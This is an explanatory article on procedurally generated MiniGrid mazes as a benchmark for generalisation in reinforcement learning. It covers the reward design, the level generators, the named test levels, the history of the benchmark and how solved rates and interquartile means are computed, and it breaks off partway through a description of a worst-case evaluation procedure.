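# Procedurally generated mazes as a test of generalisation in reinforcement learning, and the computation the test demands

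## What is a procedurally generated maze benchmark?

A procedurally generated maze benchmark tests computer programs that learn by trial and error. It measures generalisation, or how far a skill learned in one set of mazes carries over to others. An algorithm with random inputs generates mazes for the program to practise on. Researchers then put the program in new mazes and count how often it reaches the goal. In the version that became common after 2020, the maze is a small flat grid, and the program sees only a few squares at a time.

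### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward, which is often zero. Researchers count experience in environment steps, each of which is one action by one agent in one simulated maze. An episode is a single attempt, from the starting square until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time.

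The agent learns to get a high return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward for the first action. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) sets γ to 0.995 in its maze experiments, so a reward about 140 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

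A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent has observed. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from its present situation if it follows its current policy. Neural networks represent both, and training adjusts their weights.

In a maze the agent also needs memory. Two corridors can look identical through its small window while the correct turn differs, so the best action depends on where the agent has already been. Researchers call this partial observability and usually handle it with a recurrent network, which passes a list of numbers forward from each step to the next. Dennis and colleagues used a common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory), of size 256. Nobody programs what goes into the list, so the network has to learn during training whether remembering a dead end helps the agent reach the goal.

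The usual learning algorithm on this benchmark is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which works in rounds. First, the current policy plays in many copies of the environment at once. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (University College London, 2023), Jiang ran 32 copies of the maze for 256 steps each, or 8,192 environment steps per round. PPO then compares the outcome of each action with the value function's prediction. It makes the action more likely in that situation if the outcome was better than predicted, and less likely if it was worse.

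PPO limits the incentive to change an action's probability. It takes the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and its objective stops improving once that ratio rises above 1 + ε for an action being encouraged, or falls below 1 − ε for one being discouraged. With ε at 0.2, Jiang's setting for mazes, raising a successful action's probability from 0.30 improves the objective only until it reaches 0.36. The algorithm can therefore reuse the same batch several times (five in Jiang's runs) with less risk of ruining the policy. A PPO update is one round of collecting data and adjusting the policy.

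Several parts of training are random, including the network's initial weights, the mazes it trains on and the actions the policy samples. A seed is a number that fixes all this randomness for one training run, so running several seeds means training several agents independently. Results can vary widely between seeds. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, trained eight agents on random mazes with identical settings. On one spiral-shaped test maze, the agents succeeded in 51% of attempts on average, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. With eight runs, that implies a standard deviation of about 45 points, which is close to the largest possible for a percentage, so some of the agents must have solved the spiral nearly every time and others hardly ever.

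### The maze task

The mazes come from MiniGrid, an open-source library of small grid worlds. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes each world as a rectangle of tiles, where each tile is either empty or holds an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. By default, movement is not random, so an agent that chooses to turn left always turns left.

The benchmark maze measures 15 by 15 tiles. A solid wall runs round the edge, which leaves 13 by 13, or 169, squares for everything else. (Some papers therefore speak of a 13-by-13 maze and others of a 15-by-15 one, and usually mean the same thing.)

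At each step the agent observes a block of 5 by 5 tiles that includes its own square and extends ahead of it. MiniGrid's default is 7 by 7, as in *Four Rooms*, a page of the Farama Foundation's official documentation for the library. Three numbers describe each tile: the kind of object on it, its colour, and whether a door there is open, closed or locked. The full view therefore contains 75 numbers. The agent also receives the compass direction it faces. It gets no map or coordinates, and no information about where the goal is until the goal comes into view.

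The maze uses three of MiniGrid's seven actions: turn left, turn right and move forward. The other four (pick up, drop, toggle and done) have no effect. Some versions of the benchmark, including Jiang's, still offer all seven, so an untrained agent that chooses evenly among them wastes four steps in seven on average. Mead and colleagues give their agent only the three that work. Each turn takes a step, and the agent can't move sideways or backward, so in a dead end it needs two steps to turn round before it can walk out.

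An episode ends at the goal or at the step limit, normally 250. The reward is zero at every step except the one that reaches the goal, where it is

1 − 0.9 × (T / Tmax),

with T the number of steps taken and Tmax the limit. Take a maze that the agent solves in 20 steps, say 16 moves forward and 4 turns. Then T/Tmax is 20/250 = 0.08, the deduction is 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072, and the reward is 0.928. An agent that arrives on the very last step gets 0.1, and one that never arrives gets 0. Jiang's thesis prints the formula without the 0.9, which would give 0.92 for the 20-step solution and nothing at all for arriving on step 250. MiniGrid's documentation has the 0.9, and so do Dennis and colleagues and Mead and colleagues.

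This reward is sparse. The agent earns nothing for getting closer to the goal, so early in training it has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn from the reward. The reward also mixes success with speed. Suppose one agent solves every maze in 200 steps each, while another solves a third of the mazes in 20 steps each and fails the rest. The first averages a reward of 0.28 and the second 0.31, so the agent that fails most mazes scores higher. This is a good reason to report the solved rate, which is the share of episodes that end at the goal.

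### How a program builds a level

One fully specified maze, with its walls, goal square and starting square, is a level. Procedural generation means that an algorithm produces levels from random inputs, so nobody has to draw them. The generator in Jiang's thesis is about as simple as such a thing can be:

1. Start with the empty grid and its border.
2. Choose one of the 169 inner squares and put a wall there. If it already holds a wall, do nothing. Do this 50 times.
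3. Choose a square for the goal and another for the agent. If a choice lands on a wall, take a random empty square instead.

If every choice is uniformly random, this is the generator for domain randomisation, the baseline in which an agent trains on levels from a fixed generator. Some of the 50 choices fall on squares that already hold walls, so a level has about 43 walls on average, roughly a quarter of the grid. Dennis and colleagues place the agent first, then the goal, then the walls, but the result is much the same.

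The procedure does not check that a path exists, so some levels cannot be solved. The agent cannot move diagonally, so walls on the two squares next to a corner goal seal it off. At this density of walls, that happens to about one corner goal in fifteen. A goal away from the edges is sealed off if it has walls on all four sides, which happens in about 0.4% of cases. Longer barriers can also cut the grid in two, and the agent's square can be sealed off in the same way as the goal. A program can detect an unsolvable level by computing the shortest path. Dennis and colleagues recorded a path length of zero for these levels.

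An unsolvable level returns zero whatever the agent does, so the agent learns nothing about reaching a goal from the steps it spends there. This problem is tolerable in mazes but much worse in other puzzles. Mead and colleagues also tried Sokoban, in which the agent pushes boxes onto storage squares. Most random Sokoban levels tend to be impossible, since a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. Their agents trained by domain randomisation solved none of the 20 Sokoban test levels, though impossible levels are probably only part of the reason, because many of the possible ones are hard. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) complain in *PACE* that random generation often yields levels that are either trivial or effectively unsolvable. Most work on choosing training levels starts from this problem.

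Small changes to the generator can greatly affect which mazes agents learn to solve. Dennis and colleagues tried an alternative that visits the 169 squares in order and at each one places the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, moving the agent or goal if it was already on the grid. Both generators were meant to be operated by a learning program. The longest mazes that agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps with the alternative, compared with about 15 with the original. Dennis and colleagues guess that random choices produce more impossible levels with the alternative. A simpler cause may be that, if the four options are equally likely, the agent and the goal both keep moving until the end of the sweep and finish close together near the last corner.

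Even small grids allow many levels. With n free squares, there are n places for the agent and n − 1 for the goal, and each remaining square can be a wall or empty, which gives n(n − 1) × 2^(n − 2) levels. A 3 by 3 grid allows 9,216 levels, and a 5 by 5 grid allows about 5 billion. The benchmark's 13 by 13 grid, with at most 50 walls, allows around 6 × 10^47. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *minimax*, a report on a fast maze simulator, put the experience needed to reproduce a typical result at 10^8 to 10^9 environment steps. Even if every episode lasted a single step, an agent would meet only a tiny fraction of the levels, so it could not memorise them all.

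### A family of environments with free parameters

The theory behind the benchmark has to describe both each maze and the whole collection of mazes. The standard model of a single maze is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means the agent sees some function of the state rather than the state itself.

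Dennis and colleagues extended this to the underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP, by adding a set of free parameters. In the notation of Jiang's thesis, a UPOMDP is the tuple (S, A, Ω, P, R, O, γ, Θ), and each element has a clear counterpart in the maze.

| Symbol | General meaning | In the maze task |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the environment | The full map, the agent's square and direction, the step count |
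| A | Actions | Left, right, forward |
| Ω | Possible observations | Every 5-by-5 view, with a direction |
| P | How a state and an action lead to the next state | Forward moves one square unless a wall blocks the way |
| R | Reward | 1 − 0.9(T/Tmax) at the goal, otherwise 0 |
| O | How a state gives rise to an observation | Cuts the 5-by-5 view out of the map |
| γ | Discount factor | 0.995 |
| Θ | Free parameters | Positions of the walls, the goal and the start |

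Choosing one value θ from Θ turns the underspecified process into an ordinary POMDP, called a level. The original definition also lets the parameters change at every time step (the paper's example is a simulated robot with extra forces acting on it), but in the maze they stay constant for the whole episode. The agent does not observe θ. If it did, it would have the full map from the start, and the task would become planning a route.

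Θ does not cover every feature of the environment. Jiang and colleagues separate free parameters, which vary from level to level, from static ones such as the size of the maze, which stay fixed once the software starts. No setting of θ produces a larger grid, so a larger grid lies outside the family of mazes on which the agent trained.

Generalisation can be defined using V(π, θ), the expected return of policy π on level θ. Yuan and colleagues define the training objective as the average of V(π, θ) over levels drawn from a test distribution that is unknown to the training procedure. The algorithm can only draw levels from a training distribution, and improvement on those levels may not carry over to the test levels. What counts as generalisation therefore depends on the choice of test distribution.

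### Training levels, fresh levels and levels of another kind

Reports of success in mazes can rest on any of three tests, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

The least demanding evaluation is to score the agent on the levels it trained on. If those levels are a fixed list, a high score may reflect memory alone. Movement in MiniGrid is deterministic, so a sequence of turns and steps that solved a level once will solve it again. An agent that recognises the opening view can therefore replay the route without any general skill at navigation.

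Testing on fresh levels from the same generator removes that possibility. Researchers call this an in-distribution test, because the new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. Jiang trained agents on a fixed list of 4,000 levels of a MiniGrid task with up to four rooms, then tested them on the full range of levels the generator could produce. The difference between the training score and the score on fresh levels is the generalisation gap, which measures how much of the performance was specific to the training levels.

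On the standard maze benchmark, this gap largely disappears when an agent trains by domain randomisation. There are about 10^47 levels to draw from, so practically every training level is new to the agent, and the training score already measures performance on unseen levels from the same distribution. The gap can return with methods that store and repeat levels. A good score under domain randomisation is evidence of generalisation, but only to other mazes with randomly scattered walls.

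An out-of-distribution test uses levels that the training generator would produce rarely or never. Spirals, for example, are rare because the random generator gives the same probability to every layout with a given number of walls, and very few of those layouts are spirals. An agent could train for years without meeting anything that resembles one. Levels outside Θ never appear in training. Jiang's thesis includes test mazes of 21 by 21, 51 by 51 and 101 by 101 tiles, which a generator for a 15-by-15 grid cannot produce.

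The benchmark's main scores come from out-of-distribution tests, mostly on a small set of hand-designed mazes; Mead and colleagues use eight. The tests are zero-shot, meaning that the agent's weights are not trained further on the new mazes, though its recurrent memory still updates within each episode.

In the 2020 experiments, agents that Dennis and colleagues trained on random levels coped well when only the number of walls changed, but they never solved a hand-designed labyrinth. The eight agents of Mead and colleagues, also trained on random levels, did much better, with a 51% success rate on the spiral and 100% on two mazes made of sixteen rooms. All of these test levels were out of distribution in some respect, so that label alone is a poor guide to a level's difficulty.

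It is not always obvious whether a test level lies within the training distribution. Dennis and colleagues classed a level with four connected rooms as a within-distribution test because its number of walls lay in the training range, though they noted that random sampling would be unlikely to produce that arrangement. The pattern of its walls was unlike anything the agent had trained on. Anyone claiming out-of-distribution success therefore needs to name the property that changed between training and test.

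## Why did partially observable mazes become a standard test?

For years, researchers trained an agent on a video game and tested it on the same levels. The usual test was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games. These games played out identically whenever the player pressed the same buttons, so a program could score well by memorising what to press. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) give the extreme example of Brute, which searches for a good fixed sequence of button presses and ignores the screen. In results from 2015, Brute outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 games.

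Researchers addressed this problem with procedurally generated levels of several kinds, including mazes. Partially observable mazes then became standard, partly because they suit the research and partly because an influential 2020 paper used them and later researchers wanted to compare their results with its results.

### Early experiments on memorisation

Before 2018, researchers commonly guarded against memorising by adding noise. With "sticky actions", for instance, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one, which disrupts a fixed sequence of moves. Zhang and colleagues tested whether noise also reveals whether a neural network has memorised its levels.

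Their agents moved around small grids and saw the whole map. Two objects were worth 1 point each, two others cost a point each, and a last object ended the episode and paid 0.1, so a perfect score was 2.1. In the simplest version the grid was an empty 9 by 9 room, with the objects in different places on each level. The agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and then played new levels from the same generator. All four groups had perfect training scores. On new levels they scored −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 respectively. (These are averages over the best three of 20 training runs, ranked by training score.)

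Zhang and colleagues also tried levels with no rule to learn. They flipped the sign of each object's reward at random and kept the result fixed for that level, so an agent could only do well by remembering individual levels. Agents trained on 1,000 such levels still averaged 2.0 on them, but about −0.1 on new ordinary levels. Adding randomness to the game did not reveal memorisation, because agents could recover from small disturbances. Agents that had memorised ten levels kept high scores on them even when the game repeated a quarter of their actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended separate training and test levels, even for games with randomness.

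*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin, to measure how many training levels agents need to generalise to new ones. Agents trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels and 67% of new ones. The paper also includes a less famous experiment on RandomMazes, which is closer to the later benchmark. Its mazes are 3 to 25 squares across, and the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch around itself and has an LSTM for memory. The table gives the percentage of levels solved after 256 million environment steps.

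| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | RandomMazes, training levels | RandomMazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | not run | not run | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | not run | not run | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

The gap in performance between training levels and new levels fell below one percentage point at 8,000 training levels in CoinRun and at 64,000 in the mazes, about eight times as many. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the need for memory makes generalisation harder, but they did not train agents on the same mazes with the whole map visible, so their experiment can't confirm this. Dennis and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which a partial view improved generalisation in grid worlds. This is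 plausible because a small window looks much the same in many different mazes, while a full map rarely repeats.

Both of these experiments drew training and test levels from one generator. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, went further and tested agents on levels that people had designed. They first trained agents on one human-designed level of a simplified Zelda, where the player finds a key and leaves by a door. The agents scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level but between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four human-designed levels, and they did worse than an agent acting at random on three of those four.

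Training on generated levels helped in Zelda, but in Frogs, a version of the road-crossing game Frogger, it didn't carry over to human-designed levels. Agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the five human-designed ones. One of the five has a river on the player's starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four resemble a small group of the generated levels, and Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain why the agents failed on them too. The maze benchmark later also used generated levels for training and hand-designed ones for testing.

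### From MiniGrid and Procgen to the mazes of 2020

By 2019, mazes were a familiar test for agents with memory. *A Short Survey On Memory Based Reinforcement Learning*, published that year, lists 2D and 3D mazes among the environments common to most work on such agents, and describes tests on layouts the agents had not seen in training.

MiniGrid, the library behind the benchmark, appeared in 2018. It began at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, mainly as a tool for graduate students, and its developers cared most about making it simple and easy to modify. It needs little other software, and in one of the developers' examples, the code that lays out a new world takes 26 lines. An older library called MazeBase offered similar grids, but it was written in Lua, which made it hard to combine with the Python tools most researchers use. By 2023, MiniGrid and its 3D counterpart together had about 2,400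 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), from the OpenAI group behind CoinRun, introduced Procgen, a much broader test made up of 16 games with generated levels. In the standard hard setting, an agent trains on 500 levels of a game for 200 million steps and is scored on the full range of levels. This takes about 24 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. An easier setting uses 200 levels and 25 million steps, and takes about 3 GPU-hours. Training once on each of the 16 games therefore takes about 384 GPU-hours in the hard setting and 48 in the easy one, before any repeats with other seeds.

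Procgen confirmed the earlier studies' findings on many more games. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Agents trained on levels in a fixed order, as in an Atari game, got through the first several and looked competent, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a Procgen competition at NeurIPS 2020, for which the organisers built four extra games and held them back for the evaluation.

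One of Procgen's 16 games is a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese, but the task differs from the MiniGrid maze. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) notes that the picture shows the mouse, the cheese and every wall at each step. Cobbe and colleagues designed Procgen to need little or no memory, and agents without a recurrent network did about as well as agents with one. They also supplied a harder variant of the maze that shows only a small patch around the mouse. Procgen carves its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two open squares, whereas the MiniGrid generator scatters walls at random, and most of its layouts don't look much like mazes.

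The paper that made the MiniGrid maze a standard was the one by Dennis and colleagues in 2020. It introduced PAIRED, a method in which one program learns to build levels that a second agent can solve and the agent in training cannot yet. PAIRED needs an environment whose levels a program can put together piece by piece. A grid of walls is ideal for this, because each decision is just the choice of a square. A typical Procgen level comes from a single random number, so a level-building program has no wall to move. (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, whose own benchmark appears below, make this complaint about most benchmarks with generated levels.)

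The results left later researchers plenty of room for improvement. Agents trained with PAIRED solved a hand-designed test level called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained on random levels solved neither, and an alternative method that simply built the hardest levels it could reached 10% and 0%. Each percentage comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five seeds, but the ordering was clear. By 2023, according to Jiang and colleagues, this maze benchmark was included in most work on unsupervised environment design (UED), the name Dennis and colleagues gave to the automatic design of training levels.

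### How good are the reasons for using mazes?

Jiang and colleagues defend mazes as a "petri dish" for trying ideas quickly before moving to something bigger. They say that a maze's difficulty is easy to judge from the number of walls and the distance to the goal, that there are enormously many possible layouts, and that mazes test decisions under partial observability. Researchers can also find the exact shortest path and simulate a small grid with little compute. Some of these reasons are stronger than others.

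The usual measures only partly capture how difficult a maze is. The four-room test level of Dennis and colleagues has as many walls as an ordinary training level, yet nearly straight paths usually solve it, so wall count alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The length of the shortest path is a better guide, but it measures how far someone with a map would have to walk. A plain corridor and a corridor with long dead ends branching off it can have the same shortest path, and an agent without a map may have to search every branch of the second. Jiang and colleagues mention other measures, such as resistance distance, which treats the maze as an electrical circuit and accounts for every route between two points, but papers usually report wall counts and path lengths.

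The number of layouts matters less than whether the generator often produces the structures that appear in the test. There must be enough layouts to make memorising them infeasible, but about 100,000 levels were enough for that in RandomMazes, so the benchmark maze's roughly 10^47 levels are far more than needed. A large number also doesn't guarantee the right kind of variety. Justesen and colleagues estimate that their generators could produce around 10^8 different levels at low difficulty and 10^24 at high difficulty, but their Frogs agents still failed on all five human-designed levels.

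The partial view makes memory useful, which the standard Procgen maze does not. But the solved rate does not distinguish an agent that forgot which corridors it had tried from one that never learned to search. The episode also ends when the agent first reaches the goal, so it never has to find its way back to a place it has seen. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) introduces Memory Maze, a benchmark that tries to separate memory from exploration. Each 3D maze holds several coloured objects for the agent to find. The walls and objects stay fixed during an episode, so an agent that remembers where they are scores better. The design also avoids the hard search for a first reward that many older maze tests involve.

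The best reason is probably that shortest paths can be computed. Researchers can use them to identify unsolvable levels, track how long a path the agent can manage as training goes on, and calculate the best possible return on any level, which is unknown for most video games. But the shortest path is a harsh standard for an agent that sees only a small window of the maze. Without a map, even a perfect searcher sometimes has to look down the wrong corridor, so part of the gap between an agent's return and the maximum is unavoidable.

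Simulation speed was a weak reason to choose mazes in 2020. A single copy of the MiniGrid maze ran at about 2,000 steps a second, while Procgen's games ran at thousands of steps a second on one processor core. Speed became a much stronger reason in 2023, when Jiang and colleagues rewrote the maze to run on graphics processors.

### What a shared test costs

The remaining reason is habit, and it is a respectable one. If two groups test their methods on different mazes, nobody can tell whose method is better. Jiang and colleagues therefore made their fast version, AMaze, an exact copy of the earlier MiniGrid mazes, including the whole set of test levels, so that new scores could stand beside old ones. (Godin-Dubois and colleagues use the name AMaze for an unrelated maze program, so a score "on AMaze" means little until the reader knows which one it is.)

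However, conclusions drawn from this one task may not hold for others. Cobbe and colleagues gave this as a reason for building Procgen: earlier studies had found interesting trends, but in too few environments to support general conclusions. When they compared two learning algorithms on Procgen, PPO was more consistent than Rainbow, but Rainbow did significantly better in several games, so a test using only one of those games would have favoured Rainbow.

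Justesen and colleagues did work even closer to the maze research, comparing two ways of choosing training levels. One method always generated levels at full difficulty. The other started with easy levels, raised the difficulty a little after each win and lowered it after each loss. In Frogs, the adaptive method won 57% of the hardest generated levels and the fixed one won none. In Boulderdash, a digging game, the fixed method scored higher on the hardest levels, 8.3 points to 4.9, because the adaptive agents kept dying early and never got past easy levels in training. A researcher who tested on only one of these games would have concluded that adapting the difficulty is either essential or harmful, depending on the game.

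UED researchers have also tested their methods on other tasks. Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on a simulated hopping robot, and Mead and colleagues used Sokoban. But a method that fails on the shared mazes is harder to publish, even if it does well elsewhere, and this favours methods that suit small grids with fixed walls and a single goal. Reuse also makes a public test less reliable, because although the agents never train on the test mazes, researchers see the scores and can keep the ideas that raise them. The Procgen competition guarded against this by holding back four games, but a fixed, public set of mazes has no such protection.

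### Benchmarks that control other things

Several other benchmarks test generalisation with generated or varied worlds. They differ mostly in what they let the researcher hold constant.

*MazeExplorer*, by Harries, Lee and colleagues, presents a maze environment built on the first-person shooter Doom. The agent learns to collect keys in a 3D maze and then plays on maps it has not seen. Researchers can customise the environment and compare kinds of randomisation during training, some of which improved scores on unseen maps. Because the agent works from a first-person image, it has to learn to interpret that image as well as to navigate, and a failure could come from either.

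*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman et al., 2022) puts the agent in a large 3D wilderness where it must find food and avoid predators. Its 20 tasks, such as climbing, hunting and building a bridge, share the same reward, physics and available actions. Only the world changes. A jumping task, for example, puts a chasm between the agent and its food. A researcher can widen that chasm slightly without changing anything else, which gives much finer control over the difference between training and test than a handful of hand-drawn mazes does. Albrecht and colleagues also recorded 215 hours of people playing for comparison, and standard agents scored far below them. But the agent has to handle 21 dimensions of movement and a camera image, which makes it harder to tell what caused a failure.

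Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, use simple 2D mazes and control the split between training and test. Their program, Labyrinth (unrelated to the test level of the same name), is for imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying demonstrations instead of seeking reward. It stores each maze as a graph and computes a hash, a short code that identifies the layout. It rejects any new maze whose hash is already in use, so no layout can appear in both the training and test sets. The program can also list every route to the goal, so a researcher can check each of the agent's moves against the correct ones. By default the agent sees the whole maze, and even the restricted view shows the start and the goal, so Labyrinth requires much less exploration than the MiniGrid task.

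A guarantee that two mazes differ may mean only that one wall has moved, since that is enough to change the code. Gavenski and Rodrigues point out that small labyrinths with different structures often share a path to the goal, and their ready-made datasets use grids of only 3 by 3 to 5 by 5. An agent could therefore solve a new maze by following a route it memorised from another.

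## How is success on unseen mazes measured?

A new maze that differs from a training maze by only one wall is a weak test of generalisation. Researchers who use the MiniGrid benchmark mostly avoid this problem by testing on mazes with a deliberate layout, such as rooms, spirals or corridors. They then summarise thousands of attempts as one number, and their choice of summary can determine which of two agents appears better.

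### The named test levels

The usual test suite began with levels that Dennis and colleagues drew by hand. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), Jiang, Dennis and colleagues added generated mazes. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues settled on twelve levels, which later papers have reused. The descriptions below follow Jiang's thesis.

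| Level | What the agent has to do | What changes between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SixteenRooms, SixteenRooms2 | Pass through up to 16 small rooms to find the goal | Nothing |
| Labyrinth, Labyrinth2 | Follow a spiral to the goal | Nothing |
| StandardMaze, StandardMaze2, StandardMaze3 | Search a branching maze and back out of dead ends | Nothing |
| FourRooms | Find the narrow opening into the right room | The start, the goal's room and the openings |
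| SimpleCrossing | Weave through horizontal and vertical walls | The walls |
| SmallCorridor, LargeCorridor | Try one corridor after another until the goal turns up at the end of one | The corridor with the goal |
| PerfectMaze (M) | Search a 21-by-21 maze with exactly one route between any two open squares | The whole maze |

Names vary a little between papers. StandardMaze often appears as plain "Maze", for instance.

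The levels are difficult in different ways. In a 15-by-15 grid, the rooms of SixteenRooms can be only two or three squares across, so the agent's 5-by-5 view covers most of a room, and the main task is to keep moving to new rooms. Labyrinth mostly requires persistence, because the goal stays out of sight for a long time. StandardMaze is shaped like a binary tree, so the path keeps splitting in two, and after a wrong choice the agent has to return to the fork and take the other branch. In the corridor levels, even a skilled agent can't work out where the goal is without checking the corridors, and it has to remember which ones it has tried.

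PerfectMaze comes in three sizes, which Jiang calls M (21 by 21 tiles), L (51 by 51) and XL (101 by 101), and only M belongs to the suite of twelve. PerfectMaze mazes have no loops and no sealed-off areas, so an agent that keeps following the wall on one side will always reach the goal if it has enough time.

Yuan and colleagues allow 250 steps on all twelve levels, which may be too few for even a flawless search of the 21-by-21 maze. A perfect maze of that size normally has 100 cells joined by 99 passages, and each passage takes two moves, so exploring all of it and returning to the start takes 396 moves, not counting turns. The step limit could be why all five methods they compare solve this maze in only 30% to 37% of attempts. The best agents of Parker-Holder and colleagues solved it in 93% of attempts, perhaps because they had more steps. The two papers do set different limits on the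 51-by-51 version, where Parker-Holder and colleagues allow more than 5,000 steps and Yuan and colleagues allow 3,000.

Seven of the twelve levels are fixed drawings and five come from generators, although Yuan and colleagues call all twelve human-designed. A fixed drawing gives the same maze on every attempt, so attempts differ mainly because the agent samples its actions from its policy. An agent that always took its most likely action would probably succeed every time or fail every time. On a generated level, the solved rate is also an average over different layouts, or at least over different goal positions.

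Suites of eight levels, like the one Mead and colleagues used, normally include only drawings from the SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and StandardMaze families. They leave out the corridors and the mazes that change between attempts. An average over eight levels therefore can't be compared with an average over twelve, even for the same agent. Yuan and colleagues' method averages 83% over the twelve levels, with 88% on the seven drawings and 75% on the five generated levels.

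Related levels also give some skills extra weight. The three StandardMazes make up a quarter of the twelve-level score, so an agent that is good at backing out of dead ends gets credit for it three times.

### From attempts to a solved rate

The researcher tests a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's weights saved at a chosen point in training. The agent attempts each level about 100 times, and the researcher repeats this for every seed, usually eight to ten of them. Ten seeds, twelve levels and 100 attempts per level make 12,000 episodes, and the main result is the solved rate over all of them.

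To compare methods fairly, researchers commonly take each method's checkpoint after the same number of PPO updates or the same number of environment steps. Parker-Holder and colleagues match updates for most methods, while Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) match steps in *JaxUED*, a software library for this kind of research. Some methods use steps to try out levels without training on them, so they take more steps than other methods when updates are matched and get fewer updates when steps are matched.

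A hundred attempts measure one agent's success rate on one level fairly well, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. The differences between seeds are much larger, as they were on the spiral maze of Mead and colleagues. For agents trained on random levels, Yuan and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 44 points across ten seeds on Labyrinth, so the average on that level has a standard error of about 14 points. Even 1,000 attempts per seed would barely reduce this error. Halving it would take 40 seeds, and training an agent takes far more computation than testing one.

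Error bars are also hard to compare, because papers use "±" for different things. On Labyrinth, agents trained on random levels scored 45% ± 23 in Parker-Holder and colleagues' results and 68% ± 44 in Yuan and colleagues'. The ± 23 is a standard error from five runs, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 51 points, so the smaller figure does not mean that the scores varied less. Other papers plot the median with the interquartile range, as Jiang and colleagues did in 2021, or the range from the worst seed to the best, as Coward and colleagues do.

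### What the interquartile mean leaves out

Many papers summarise their scores with rliable, a software library that goes with *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a 2021 paper by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues. Two of the library's measures appear often in maze research.

The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the scores that remain after discarding the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. One score is normally one seed's solved rate on one level, so ten seeds and twelve levels give 120 scores, and the IQM averages the middle 60. The IQM is a compromise between the mean, which a few failed runs can drag down, and the median, which depends only on the middle of the list.

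The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target score, where any score above the target counts as no shortfall. A solved rate can't exceed 1, so if the target is 1, the gap is one minus the mean. This holds to three decimal places for all five methods in the results of Yuan and colleagues. The gap therefore adds nothing to the mean, but it is useful next to an IQM because it counts the lowest scores, which the IQM leaves out.

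Suppose an agent's solved rates on eight levels are 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.725 and the optimality gap is 0.275. The IQM drops the two zeros and two of the ones, and averages the remaining four scores to get 0.95. A reader who saw only the IQM would not know that the agent never solves a quarter of the levels.

Something similar happens in real results. The method of Yuan and colleagues has an IQM of 0.964 but a mean of 0.828, and it solves LargeCorridor 53% of the time and PerfectMaze (M) 36% of the time. If the top quarter of its scores were all perfect, the bottom quarter averaged about 0.38. The IQM almost certainly discarded all ten PerfectMaze scores. The paper also reports the optimality gap and the results for every level, so a careful reader can see where the method does badly.

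The IQM also depends on which scores are averaged before trimming. If Yuan and colleagues had first averaged each level over its ten seeds and then trimmed the twelve averages, the IQM would have been about 0.90. Coward and colleagues seem to average over levels first and then take the IQM over ten seeds. This discards the lowest-scoring training runs but keeps the hard levels.

Trimming makes sense if the low scores are accidents, such as a collapsed training run, but much less sense if they all come from the same two levels. Most methods tested on this benchmark aim to produce robust agents, so the levels an agent can't solve are some of the most important evidence.

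### Looking for an agent's worst levels

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, propose a measure that does the reverse of trimming and looks only at the low end. They call it the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of success, after a measure from finance that averages the losses in the worst few per cent of cases. The procedure is as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels that have a path to the goal.
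2. Let the agent attempt each level ten times.
3. Pick out the α% of levels on which it did worst. If α is 1, that means 100 levels.
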